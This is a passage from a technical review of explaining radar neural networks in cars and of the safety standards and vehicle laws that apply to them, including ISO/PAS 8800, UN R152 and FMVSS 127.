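where *C* is the harm from braking unnecessarily and *M* the harm from failing to brake. If failing to brake is nine times as harmful, the car should brake at any probability above 10 percent. The rule needs a calibrated probability, which the original Bosch network could not provide in a new scene. It also assumes that the harm is known, although unnecessary braking is far more dangerous with a truck close behind than on an empty road.

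Warnings can also help developers improve the system after the drive. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, each warning starts a recording, which developers can use to add the unfamiliar scooter to the training data. However, an object that both the network and the monitors missed will not trigger a recording.

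## What can explanations of a radar network show?

A monitor can flag a doubtful output, but to correct the fault an engineer has to find out what the output depended on. Explanation methods are meant to show this, usually by marking the parts of the input that raised or lowered the network's score. The seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) counts something as an explanation only if it makes a typical member of a particular group understand the matter in question. For example, if a navigation system directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction, the full log of traffic messages explains the detour to an engineer, but not to most drivers.

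People who work with a radar network also need different things from an explanation. A developer who wants to know why a car braked for a manhole cover has to find the echoes that raised the score, and then the gap in the training data. An assessor has to judge whether the network relies on features that will also be present on other roads, so an explanation of one frame helps little. A crash investigator needs the reason for a single output and can get it only if the car stored the input. One frame from the eight-antenna example radar holds about a million complex numbers. At 4 bytes per number and 20 frames per second, the last ten seconds before a crash would fill about 840 megabytes. If the radar passed on only the objects it detected and stored nothing, the investigator could not rerun the network.

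### Why radar is harder to explain than images

Most explanation methods come from image recognition, where people can check a heat map by eye. Heat maps are much harder to check for range-Doppler maps, as Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) also note in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*.

One reason is that a single object spreads over many cells. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) shows a car's wheels as separate speeds in the map. If a 4.5 m car drives straight towards the example radar at 10 m/s, parts of its wheels move at anything from 0 to 20 m/s. Its echoes can therefore fall anywhere in an area of 30 distance cells by 67 speed cells, so a heat map with scattered spots may be correct. The response of the same object may also vary considerably with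 small changes in angle or distance, as Engert and colleagues point out, so two correct explanations of the same car can look different.

Phase also complicates explanations. The network in *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* (Sun, Servadei and colleagues, 2022) takes the real and imaginary parts of each cell as separate inputs. When an object moves by half a millimetre, its echo can shift entirely from one part to the other. A method that scores the inputs separately may then attribute the same detection to the real part in one frame and to the imaginary part in the next. Adding the two scores removes this switching. But an object's direction lies in the phase difference between antennas, and a heat map can show only that both antennas mattered, not that the network used this difference.

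### How three methods divide up a score

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses a late layer of a convolutional network. The output of such a layer is a stack of feature maps, each of which responds to a certain pattern. The program runs the network and selects a score *s* to explain, such as the one for "pedestrian". It calculates how much *s* would change with each value in feature map *F*ₖ and averages these gradients to get a weight αₖ. Finally, it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

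*M* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*F*ₖ).

Stretching *M* to the size of the input produces a coarse heat map. If the earlier layers have shrunk the range-Doppler map eightfold in each direction, one value of *M* covers 64 cells and 1.2 m of distance, so the heat map cannot separate a pedestrian from a signpost half a metre behind. Setting negative values to zero also removes the evidence against a class, which a developer would want to see after the network misses a pedestrian.

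Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output score among the neurons of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the standard rule, given in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022), each neuron receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two neurons contribute 3 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, they receive 6 and 4, so the total stays the same.

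The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and a total of 10 is split into shares of 300 and −290. *High-resolution and reliable automatic target recognition based on photonic ISAR imaging system* (2022), which applies LRP to a classifier of radar images, therefore adds a small number ε to the size of the sum. With an ε of 0.1, the shares halve to 150 and −145, but add up to 5 instead of 10. A network that compares phases may subtract many nearly equal values, so the choice of ε could strongly affect the shares. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020), a weather study, notes that LRP was designed for classification. For networks that estimate quantities, it advises reading the results as overall trends rather than pixel by pixel. This caution also applies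 to car radar networks that estimate heading or speed.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It measures how much the output changes when an input joins each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average. With two inputs *A* and *B*, the share of *A* is

φ(*A*) = ½[*f*(*A*) − *f*(none)] + ½[*f*(*A*, *B*) − *f*(*B*)].

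Suppose a network's confidence that an object is a car is 0.9. The confidence falls to 0.5 if an engineer replaces the object's echo with noise, to 0.3 if the engineer replaces the surrounding clutter instead, and to 0.1 if the engineer replaces both. Each part's share is the average amount it adds to the confidence with and without the other part present. The object's share is the average of 0.3 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.5, which is 0.3. The clutter's share is the average of 0.5 − 0.1 and 0.9 − 0.3, which is 0.5. The two shares add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9, with the clutter contributing more than the car.

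*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists four properties that only Shapley values combine. The shares they assign to the inputs add up to the output, inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, an input that contributes nothing gets zero, and the shares for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate shares. Calculating them exactly for *M* inputs involves 2^*M* combinations, which is infeasible for 131,072 cells but easy for three regions, such as a vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter. For single cells, programs use approximations such as Deep-SHAP, which compares the input with reference values from a background dataset, as *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) explains. References from empty roads show why the network reported an object at all, while references from ordinary traffic show how this object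 differs from others.

Methods that remove inputs one at a time can also create signals that no radar would produce, because an echo usually fills two or three neighbouring cells. In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) criticise a related method, LIME, for ignoring correlations between inputs when it randomly varies them. They use a second neural network to generate more realistic variations, but the program they explain allocates a radar's time rather than detecting objects.

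### What the radar studies found

The radar-only studies are of indoor sensors. Ozbulak and colleagues used 2,347 recordings of six hand gestures by nine people. Each input had 50 range-Doppler frames, and the team padded shorter recordings with copies of a typical frame. To test Grad-CAM, they replaced one frame at a time with the typical frame and measured how much the score for the correct gesture changed. Replacing frames with high Grad-CAM values caused large changes, which is good evidence that the method can rank frames. It is weaker evidence about single cells, which the team did not replace individually. The padding was also at the end of the recordings, so any method that marks movement would agree with the test to some extent.

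In the same study, attacks on the networks exposed a limit of such rankings. Replacing a filler frame barely changed the score, and Grad-CAM gave these frames low values. Yet the team could make one network report a chosen wrong gesture in 84 percent of attempts by altering only the filler frames, typically by no more than about 1 percent of the full signal range. This attack required full knowledge of the network. A dark area in a heat map therefore means that the area had little influence on this particular output, but changes there can still cause errors.

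Sun and colleagues, some of them at Infineon, used SHAP to improve a network that counted zero to eight people in an office. They trained it on about 1.5 million frames, and it counted correctly in 65.8 percent of the test frames. In ten further rounds, they added frames that the network had got wrong. They compared each frame's SHAP values for the wrong count with those for the right one, and gave frames with a large difference more weight in training. Accuracy rose by up to 4 percentage points more than with equal weights.

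Weights based on the network's confidence worked less well, and in one of the two training set-ups they lowered accuracy. SHAP therefore seems to contain information that confidence does not. But the team did not test the same weights shuffled among the frames, which would show whether the gain came from the explanations or just from giving the added frames more weight. The experiment also didn't require anyone to understand a SHAP map, so it provides little evidence about whether such maps help a developer.

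Recent work on cars mostly concerns networks that combine radar with a camera, and comparable studies of radar-only car networks are hard to find. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) splits the output of such a combined network into a camera part, a radar part and a remainder. The method first runs the network normally and records the ratio of output to input at every activation. It then holds these ratios and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers fixed, which makes the network linear for this one input. The radar data and the camera data can then be passed through separately, and the three parts add up exactly to the original output.

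A test of the method on nuScenes driving data replaced the radar data with radar data from an unrelated scene. The radar part of the explanation should then change, while the camera part should stay the same. The table gives the correlation between each part before and after the swap.

| Values held fixed | Radar part (lower is better) | Camera part (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.76 |
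| Activations | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Normalisation | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The correlation of 0.05 shows that the radar part follows the radar data. The correlation of 1.00 is uninformative, because in a linear network with fixed ratios the camera part cannot depend on the radar. With SHAP alone, the camera's share had a correlation of only 0.69 with its original after the radar swap. Park and colleagues count this as a weakness, but in a network that really combines its sensors, the camera's importance may well depend on what the radar detects.

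The fixed ratios can hide one sensor's suppression of the other. Suppose a neuron passes on positive sums and outputs zero otherwise, and it receives +1 from the camera and −2 from the radar. Its output is zero, so the recorded ratio is zero and both sensors get a share of zero, even though the radar suppressed an object that the camera had found. An investigator who looked only at the final shares could miss this. The remainder is also hard to interpret. It contains constants and interactions between the sensors, and in the published examples it was enough by itself to detect some vehicles.

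Such a split could still help developers check whether fusion networks rely on the camera as heavily as Zhou, Wu and colleagues inferred from their attacks. Developers could measure each sensor's share directly, and should do so separately for different situations. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) analysed about 400,000 objects in a camera-lidar study, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, and found that detections by the camera alone peaked at 10 to 30 m, a range that designers usually leave to the lidar. An average over all distances hid this peak.

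*XD-RCDepth* (2025) trains a small radar-camera network, which estimates distances, to reproduce the Grad-CAM heat maps of a larger one. The small network may learn to rely on the same useful parts of the input as the larger one, but also on any misleading ones. Because it was trained to produce particular maps, its maps are also poor evidence that it works correctly.

### What a heat map proves

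A network can use other cues even when its heat map covers the object. *Building Envelope Inversion by Data-driven Interpretation of Ground Penetrating Radar* (2026) takes the agreement between SHAP values and the layers of a wall as confirmation that its network uses physically meaningful cues. The agreement supports this conclusion but does not rule out other cues. *Human Detection in Realistic Through-the-Wall Environments using Raw Radar ADC Data* (2024) found that its heat map was centred on the hidden person but extended into the area nearby, and concluded that the network also drew information from the surrounding noise.

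The Shapley example shows how a map can highlight the car even when the clutter contributed most of the confidence. If the car's share of 0.3 is spread over 100 cells and the clutter's share of 0.5 over 5,000, each car cell gets 0.003 and each clutter cell 0.0001. On a map scaled to the brightest cell, the car is then 30 times brighter than its surroundings. Grad-CAM can also mislead because, after three convolutional layers with filters seven cells wide, each value depends on 19 cells along each axis of the map. A bright spot on a car may therefore come from a guard rail a metre away.

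Researchers have measured this kind of reliance on clutter in airborne imaging radar. Their standard test dataset, MSTAR, contains images of military vehicles, and the clutter around a vehicle is often a clue to its type. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) collects the results of several earlier studies:

| Change to the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Clutter removed | 33% |
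| Vehicle masked | 27% |
| Clutter swapped in the test images | 50–60% |
| Network trained on clutter alone | Over 40% |

The first three rows come from one classifier. Removing the clutter lowered its performance almost as much as hiding the vehicle did. Part of that loss may come from images without clutter looking unnatural. The swapped images are the fairer test, and performance still fell by about 40 points on them.

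Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values for whole regions to measure how far networks overfit to clutter. Scoring whole regions avoids the problem of a large share being spread thinly over many cells. They traced the overfitting to clutter that had similar texture and relative strength in the training and test images. Car recordings can have the same flaw, for example if a team records all its pedestrians in one car park. Such a shortcut may have contributed to the drop in accuracy that Bosch measured in a new scene, though that experiment didn't test for it.

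A network can legitimately use the background, just as a CFAR detector uses the surrounding cells to set its threshold. An engineer who finds relevance outside the object has to determine whether the network is estimating the noise level or recognising the location.

One way to check whether a heat map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used, is to replace the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and recalculate the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the network has learned. This check is useful for radar because a car is often the strongest echo in its area, so a map that only marks strong cells will look convincing for any network. Ozbulak and colleagues report that their heat maps usually marked the places with the most radar activity, which an untrained network's maps might also do.

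The second check deletes the marked cells and measures how far the score falls. The engineer should replace them with noise as strong as that around them, since a block of zeros never occurs in a real recording. The engineer should also compare the result with deleting the same number of the strongest cells. If deleting either the 100 marked cells or the 100 strongest cells lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, the explanation adds nothing to a list of strong echoes. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses deletion to create the explanation itself, by repeatedly hiding random parts of a camera image and building a map from their effect on a detected box. The method does not need access to the network's weights, so an assessor could use it on a supplier's product, although radar would again need realistic replacements.

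*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) distinguishes retraining without an input from using SHAP. Retraining shows whether a new network can manage without that input, whereas SHAP examines the existing network. For instance, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that networks trained on the vehicles alone performed better than those trained on whole images. The vehicles evidently contain enough information, but this result does not show how much of it the networks trained on whole images used.

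### Models whose parts have physical meaning

Engineers can also build a model they can understand from the start instead of explaining a network afterwards. Engert and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's 2019 call to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining black boxes. The fractional Fourier filter for interference is one example of an interpretable model.

Developers can also give a network inputs with a plain meaning. *Histogram-based Deep Learning for Automotive Radar* (2023) describes each reflection by its distance, speed over the ground, echo strength and position, including height. The network classifies objects as cars, pedestrians, two-wheelers, things the car can drive over (such as a drinks can) or things it can drive under (such as a bridge). If SHAP showed that the network chose the last class mainly because of height, an engineer could understand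 and test that explanation. However, SHAP would cover only the processing after the CFAR detector, so it could not explain why the system missed a pedestrian whose echo the detector had discarded.

A stricter design is the generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve to each input and adds the results. An engineer can plot every curve and see how an input such as height affects the score. But in its basic form the model cannot learn that a weak echo means something different at 10 m than at 100 m, because that depends on echo strength and distance together. Park and colleagues consider such restrictions a serious obstacle for sensor fusion, whose purpose is to combine inputs.

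A layer can also lose its physical meaning during training. The first layer of the through-the-wall network began as an exact Fourier transform, but training could change its weights. After training, it was no longer a Fourier transform, and it suppressed noise from the wall better. Fixing the weights would have kept the layer easy to understand, but its noise suppression probably would not have improved.

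A physical model can check a neural network's output, as in the heading correction by Engert and colleagues. They distinguish this from explanation methods, which examine the network's internal workings and don't compare its output with the measured signal.

### Is explanation necessary for safety?

Markus Borg of the Swedish research institute RISE argues in the report by Greenyer and colleagues that explainability has to come first, at least for external safety assessors. In conventional development, engineers trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. If the trace ends in a neural network with millions of weights, reading the code does not help. Borg asks whether engineers should trace the requirement to the network's architecture, its weights or even single training examples. He does not expect certification until engineers can explain why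 the system is safe.

The argument against this requirement is that safety depends on how often a system fails, which an explanation does not measure. Engineers understand a CFAR detector completely, yet it can still miss a pedestrian beside a truck. Careful tests and independent monitors would reveal dangerous behaviour even in a network that nobody understands. A convincing but wrong heat map could persuade an assessor to accept weak evidence. *Network Analysis for Explanation* (Kuwajima and Tanaka, 2017) notes that heat maps show which areas matter but not how the network reaches its answer. It proposes labelling internal features with words such as "furs" or "rubber tires", but this would be difficult for radar patterns that people cannot recognise.

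The vehicle images support both sides. The network scored 98 percent on the ordinary test, which completely missed its reliance on clutter because the training and test images shared that clutter. Another test, with swapped clutter, exposed the problem most clearly and required no view inside the network. But someone had to suspect the clutter before designing that test, and attribution methods are useful for raising such suspicions.

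Heat maps cannot yet make up for the limits of testing and monitoring described earlier, because none of the radar studies measured whether the maps help people predict when a network will fail. Grad-CAM and SHAP explain single outputs, whereas the explanation Borg wants is an argument for why the whole system is safe, and that argument can rest largely on tests.

The most defensible way to use an explanation of a single output is to turn it into a prediction that can be tested. If a heat map suggests that a network recognises pedestrians partly by the wall behind them, a test team can record the same people in front of a hedge and count how many the network misses.

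## What do safety standards and vehicle law require?

As of December 2026, no major safety standard or vehicle law requires a carmaker to explain the individual outputs of a radar network, and none sets a maximum error rate for the network itself. The standards require an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, while the laws mostly require tests of the finished car.

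The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes most of the relevant standards, which are voluntary. "Shall" in an ISO standard marks a requirement that a company must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation. Carmakers often require conformity in supplier contracts, and a court may treat a standard as a record of good practice. Vehicle law, by contrast, binds every manufacturer in the market. In the European Union, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars and the government can test them afterwards.

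The gaps between these documents are easiest to see for a single component, such as a neural network that decides from radar echoes whether an object is a pedestrian. In this example, the car uses the network's output for emergency braking, and the driver remains responsible.

### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards that arise when an electronic system malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the injuries (1 to 3), how common the driving situation is (1 to 4) and how hard it is for the people involved to prevent harm (1 to 3). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

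If a fault makes the classifier report ghost pedestrians, the car could brake hard on a motorway. People could die (3), another car is often close behind (4), and its driver can hardly avoid the crash (3), so the hazard gets level D. If a fault makes the classifier miss pedestrians, people could also die (3) and could hardly prevent the crash by then (3), but a driver rarely needs emergency braking (1), so the hazard gets level A. A real team might choose other ratings. In a car with level 3 automation, where the driver may look away, the car itself has to react to every pedestrian, so misses could also reach level D.

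ISO 26262 sets target failure rates only for random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out transistor. These are below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at level D and below 10⁻⁷ at level C. For software, the standard prescribes development methods and recommends them more strongly at higher levels. The assumption is that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software to an acceptable level.

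Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 such methods and examined which verification and testing methods still work for machine learning. They identified two obstacles: the missing specification described earlier, and the fact that nobody can read a neural network's weights as they would read program code. For each integrity level, they calculated the share of methods that remain usable as

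*S* = Σ *C*·*R* / Σ *R*.

*C* is 1 if a method still works and 0 if it doesn't. *R* is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The table gives the averages over the four levels.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot read the model | 26% | 97% |

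The radar classifier has both problems, so it can score at most 26 percent for verification and 52 percent for testing, the lower figure in each column. The study appeared a few months before the second edition of the standard, so the exact shares may have changed.

Code review, for example, is poorly suited to neural networks. A reviewer can confirm that the program multiplies and adds the weights correctly, but not that the weights will make the network detect pedestrians. The coverage measures discussed earlier are no better suited, because a network's code consists mostly of loops that every input runs through completely, so a single radar frame may achieve nearly full coverage.

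### Hazards without a fault

A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost is usually working as built, so the mistake falls under ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO 26262 would apply instead if a memory error had altered one of the network's weights. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO 21448 applies especially to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1 to level 5, so it covers the classifier.

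The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A pedestrian hidden by a truck's echo is a known hazardous scenario. An unknown one might involve a type of clothing that reflects so little at 77 GHz that nobody has yet recorded it. Engineers have to reduce both kinds of hazardous scenario until the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for triggering conditions, such as a wet radar cover, and test the car's response to them. They then search for unknown hazards through road driving and simulation, and keep watching for new ones after the car is on sale.

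The manufacturer has to define an acceptance criterion, for example that the car causes no more harm than a careful human driver, and derive a validation target from it, such as a number of test hours. The standard does not give these numbers, so two carmakers can follow it with very different targets for the same kind of radar. The standard also mainly covers the vehicle and its functions. While it was still in development, Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that, unlike ISO 26262, it did not set requirements for writing the software itself.

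### ISO/PAS 8800 and the network itself

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the closest match for the classifier. It covers AI in safety-related electronics of series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, and focuses on machine learning. It extends ISO 26262 to cover faults in the AI and ISO 21448 to cover wrong outputs that occur without a fault. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses to publish guidance faster than it could with a full standard. Since February 2026, ISO has listed it as an "International Standard to be revised", so a carmaker starting a radar project now should expect changes.

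The specification applies whether AI performs the driving function or serves as a safety mechanism, so it also covers a runtime monitor that is itself a neural network.

Its introduction explains that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore focuses on principles for each project to use in writing its own assurance argument. It contains requirements for conformity, but projects largely choose their own evidence and targets.

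The main clauses follow a lifecycle. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI, choose an architecture, prepare the data, test the system and analyse its possible failures. They repeat these steps when the results are not good enough. For the pedestrian classifier, the most relevant clauses are these:

| Clause | Subject | Possible use for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Assurance argument | Justify why the remaining misses and ghosts are acceptable |
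| 9 | AI safety requirements, including input space, metrics and thresholds | State distances, weather and permitted miss rates |
| 11 | Data | Decide how many pedestrians to record, in what conditions and with how many radar units |
| 12 | Verification and validation | Test the classifier alone, then together with the rest of the AI system |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Trace a group of misses to its cause |
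| 14 | Operation | Collect field data, and revalidate after retraining |

The data clause is more demanding than usual practice in radar research. It requires a dataset to have its own lifecycle, including safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A team applying it to K-Radar, the weather dataset with only six minutes of heavy snow, would have to justify that amount before training a safety function on the dataset.

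ISO/PAS 8800 takes its safety-related properties of AI from a longer list in ISO/IEC 22989, the general standard for AI terminology. That list includes robustness and explainability. One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 discusses the properties in more detail, another describes design and development measures, and a third gives typical performance metrics for machine learning. ISO labels all three informative, which means they contain no requirements. In the draft of August 2024, ISO listed distribution shift, confidence calibration and saliency maps (heat maps of the input) among the topics of the annex on measures. A developer can claim conformity without following the annex's guidance on these topics.

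### Related standards

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The specification would apply to the classifier if the carmaker reused it in a car that drives itself, but not while the classifier only supports emergency braking for a human driver.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers functional safety and AI in all industries. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing safety standards fit it. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for Class III. The classifier probably belongs in Class II at best, because nobody can fully specify its task. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts many of the report's concepts to cars but does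 not explicitly use its classes. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been developing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

UL 4600 is also voluntary. The American standards organisation UL published its third edition in 2023. It applies to products that operate without human supervision, so it does not fit the classifier in its present role. It requires a safety case, independent assessment and indicators that show during operation whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. It sets no minimum performance for a sensor or a network.

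IEEE 3116 covers performance metrics and test methods for automotive radar. Such tests can measure, for example, the distance at which the sensor detects a reflector of known strength. The results would help engineers define the classifier's inputs and compare a replacement radar with the original. But a good sensor result does not show how often the network then recognises a pedestrian.

### United Nations rules

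Most European countries, Japan, Australia and many other countries base their vehicle law on regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) covers emergency braking in cars and vans and entered into force on 22 January 2020. Countries that apply it make it binding through their own law. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft for consultation, includes a later version of the regulation.

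UN R152 requires track tests with targets that represent vehicles and pedestrians, and later versions add bicycles. An audit annex also requires the manufacturer to document the system's design and safety concept. The regulation's amendments use "robustness" in a narrower sense than machine learning does. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, describes one amendment as improving the robustness of the test procedure through the number of runs and the analysis of failures. The regulation allows up to 10 percent of the pedestrian runs to fail. A network that passes these tests may still fail when the radar warms up or its cover gets wet.

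Another amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020), improved the part of the audit that deals with false reactions. Further changes are likely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026) shows that the reliability and performance of emergency braking were on UN experts' agenda in January 2026. In March, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved a new working group on the subject.

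UN R171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together while the driver supervises. It has been in force since 22 September 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) distinguishes three strengths of requirement:

- "The system shall" marks something the system must always do, including in every relevant test.
- "The system shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which success is not always possible.
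- "The system shall be designed to" applies where an assessor can judge the design more easily than the performance.

This wording suits perception networks because it separates results that a test can confirm from aims that no finite test can guarantee. The rule combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring by the manufacturer after sale. It defines detection range as the distance at which the system reliably recognises an object after allowing for sensor wear over the vehicle's life, so a manufacturer cannot base that range on a new radar alone. But the definition does not specify a rate of ageing, and researchers have not yet measured how ageing affects a deployed radar network.

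The monitoring is also limited by R171's definition of a safety-critical event, which requires that the system was switched on and that a collision either injured someone enough to need medical help or triggered airbags or similar protection. If the classifier misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, the event does not count, although it would be valuable evidence about the network. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts sent a further series of amendments to R171 for a vote in June 2026.

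UN R185, a new regulation for automated driving systems, is not yet in force. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN forum approved it on 24 June 2026, together with a parallel global technical regulation. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described the two as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of R185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

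R185 relies on a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The parallel regulation is GTR No. 26 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Its draft likewise did not prescribe a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley. Countries such as the United States and Canada would have to write the regulation into their own law before it could bind a manufacturer.

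### European Union law

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires emergency braking in new cars, and since July 2026 every new car sold has also had to brake for pedestrians and cyclists. The technical requirements come from UN R152, so EU law applies to the classifier in the same way as the UN rule, through tests of the car and an audit of the system's design.

In 2022, the EU adopted a separate regulation for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this also avoids unreasonable risk. The indicative figure is the closest any of these laws comes to a numerical failure target for driving. The regulation applies it to the whole vehicle and doesn't divide it among sensors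 or networks.

The EU AI Act of 2024 has little direct effect on the classifier. Its first annex lists the vehicle type-approval laws in a section that Article 2 exempts from most of the Act's obligations. The Act does require the European Commission to take the obligations for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Those obligations cover data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and they require a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. If the Commission includes the transparency requirement in vehicle law, it will have to decide what transparency means for a braking system whose output the driver never sees.

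The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so the timetable may have changed. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the Omnibus's entry into force among other news.

### The US emergency braking rule

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, is the most specific of these laws. It applies to most new cars and light trucks built from 1 September 2029 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*). On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving this date to 1 September 2031 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal is not final, so 2029 remains the legal date. A carmakers' association has challenged the rule in court, but Harris, Cheatum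 and Brown reported in April 2026 that the case was on hold (*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

The car must warn the driver and then stop or slow down without touching a pedestrian mannequin. The table shows the highest test speed in each scenario.

| Pedestrian | Highest car speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing faster from the left | 60 km/h | Day |
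| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 65 km/h | Day and dark |

The child scenario is especially difficult for radar because the mannequin crosses one metre beyond two parked vehicle targets, whose strong echoes could mask the mannequin's. Radar has an advantage in the dark tests, but the headlamps are on, so a camera may also detect the pedestrian.

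The test conditions exclude many of the input changes known to affect radar networks. Rain, fog and smoke are not permitted, the sensors must be clean, and the air temperature must be between 0 and 40 °C. The car may not pass under a bridge or sign. Apart from the test objects, nothing may stand within 7.4 m of either side of its path, which rules out nearby guard rails and hedges. No test includes interference from another car's radar.

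There are only two tests for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate lying flat on the road. In the other, it passes between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, about a quarter of full braking on a dry road. Neither test includes a bridge, so a car that brakes for every bridge could still pass.

The rule does require the system to continuously detect malfunctions, including poor performance caused only by a blocked sensor, and to show the driver a warning light. It doesn't specify how much water, snow or mud must trigger the light. NHTSA's proposal would add a procedure to check that the system detects malfunctions and warns the driver.

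### From a passed test to one classifier

A successful vehicle test is weak evidence that the radar classifier works. FMVSS 127 does not require radar, so a car whose radar network never recognised a pedestrian could pass every test if its camera did.

Even a car that relies on radar alone can pass despite many classifier errors. In the test with a standing pedestrian at 55 km/h, the measured approach starts four seconds before contact, at a distance of 61 m. If the car brakes at 9 m/s² and needs half a second to confirm the object and build up brake pressure, it has to recognise the pedestrian by about 21 m. At 20 frames per second, the classifier could miss the pedestrian in the first 50 or so frames and still pass if it worked reliably afterwards. An engineer can use this calculation to set a requirement for the classifier, but the result depends on the brakes, the tracker and the speed.

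The table compares the main weaknesses of radar networks with the rules that come closest to addressing them.

| Weakness | Closest test or rule for the vehicle | Closest standard for the component | Number prescribed for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | Mannequin tests in UN R152 and FMVSS 127 | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 9 and 12 | None |
| Ghost objects | Two false-braking tests in FMVSS 127, audit in UN R152 | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 9 and 12 | None |
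| Rain or a dirty cover | Warning light in FMVSS 127 | ISO 21448, as triggering conditions | None |
| Ageing of the sensor | Definition of detection range in UN R171 | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | None |
| Interference from other radars | No test in FMVSS 127 | ISO 21448, as a triggering condition | None |
| Misleading confidence | None | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 9 and an informative annex | None |
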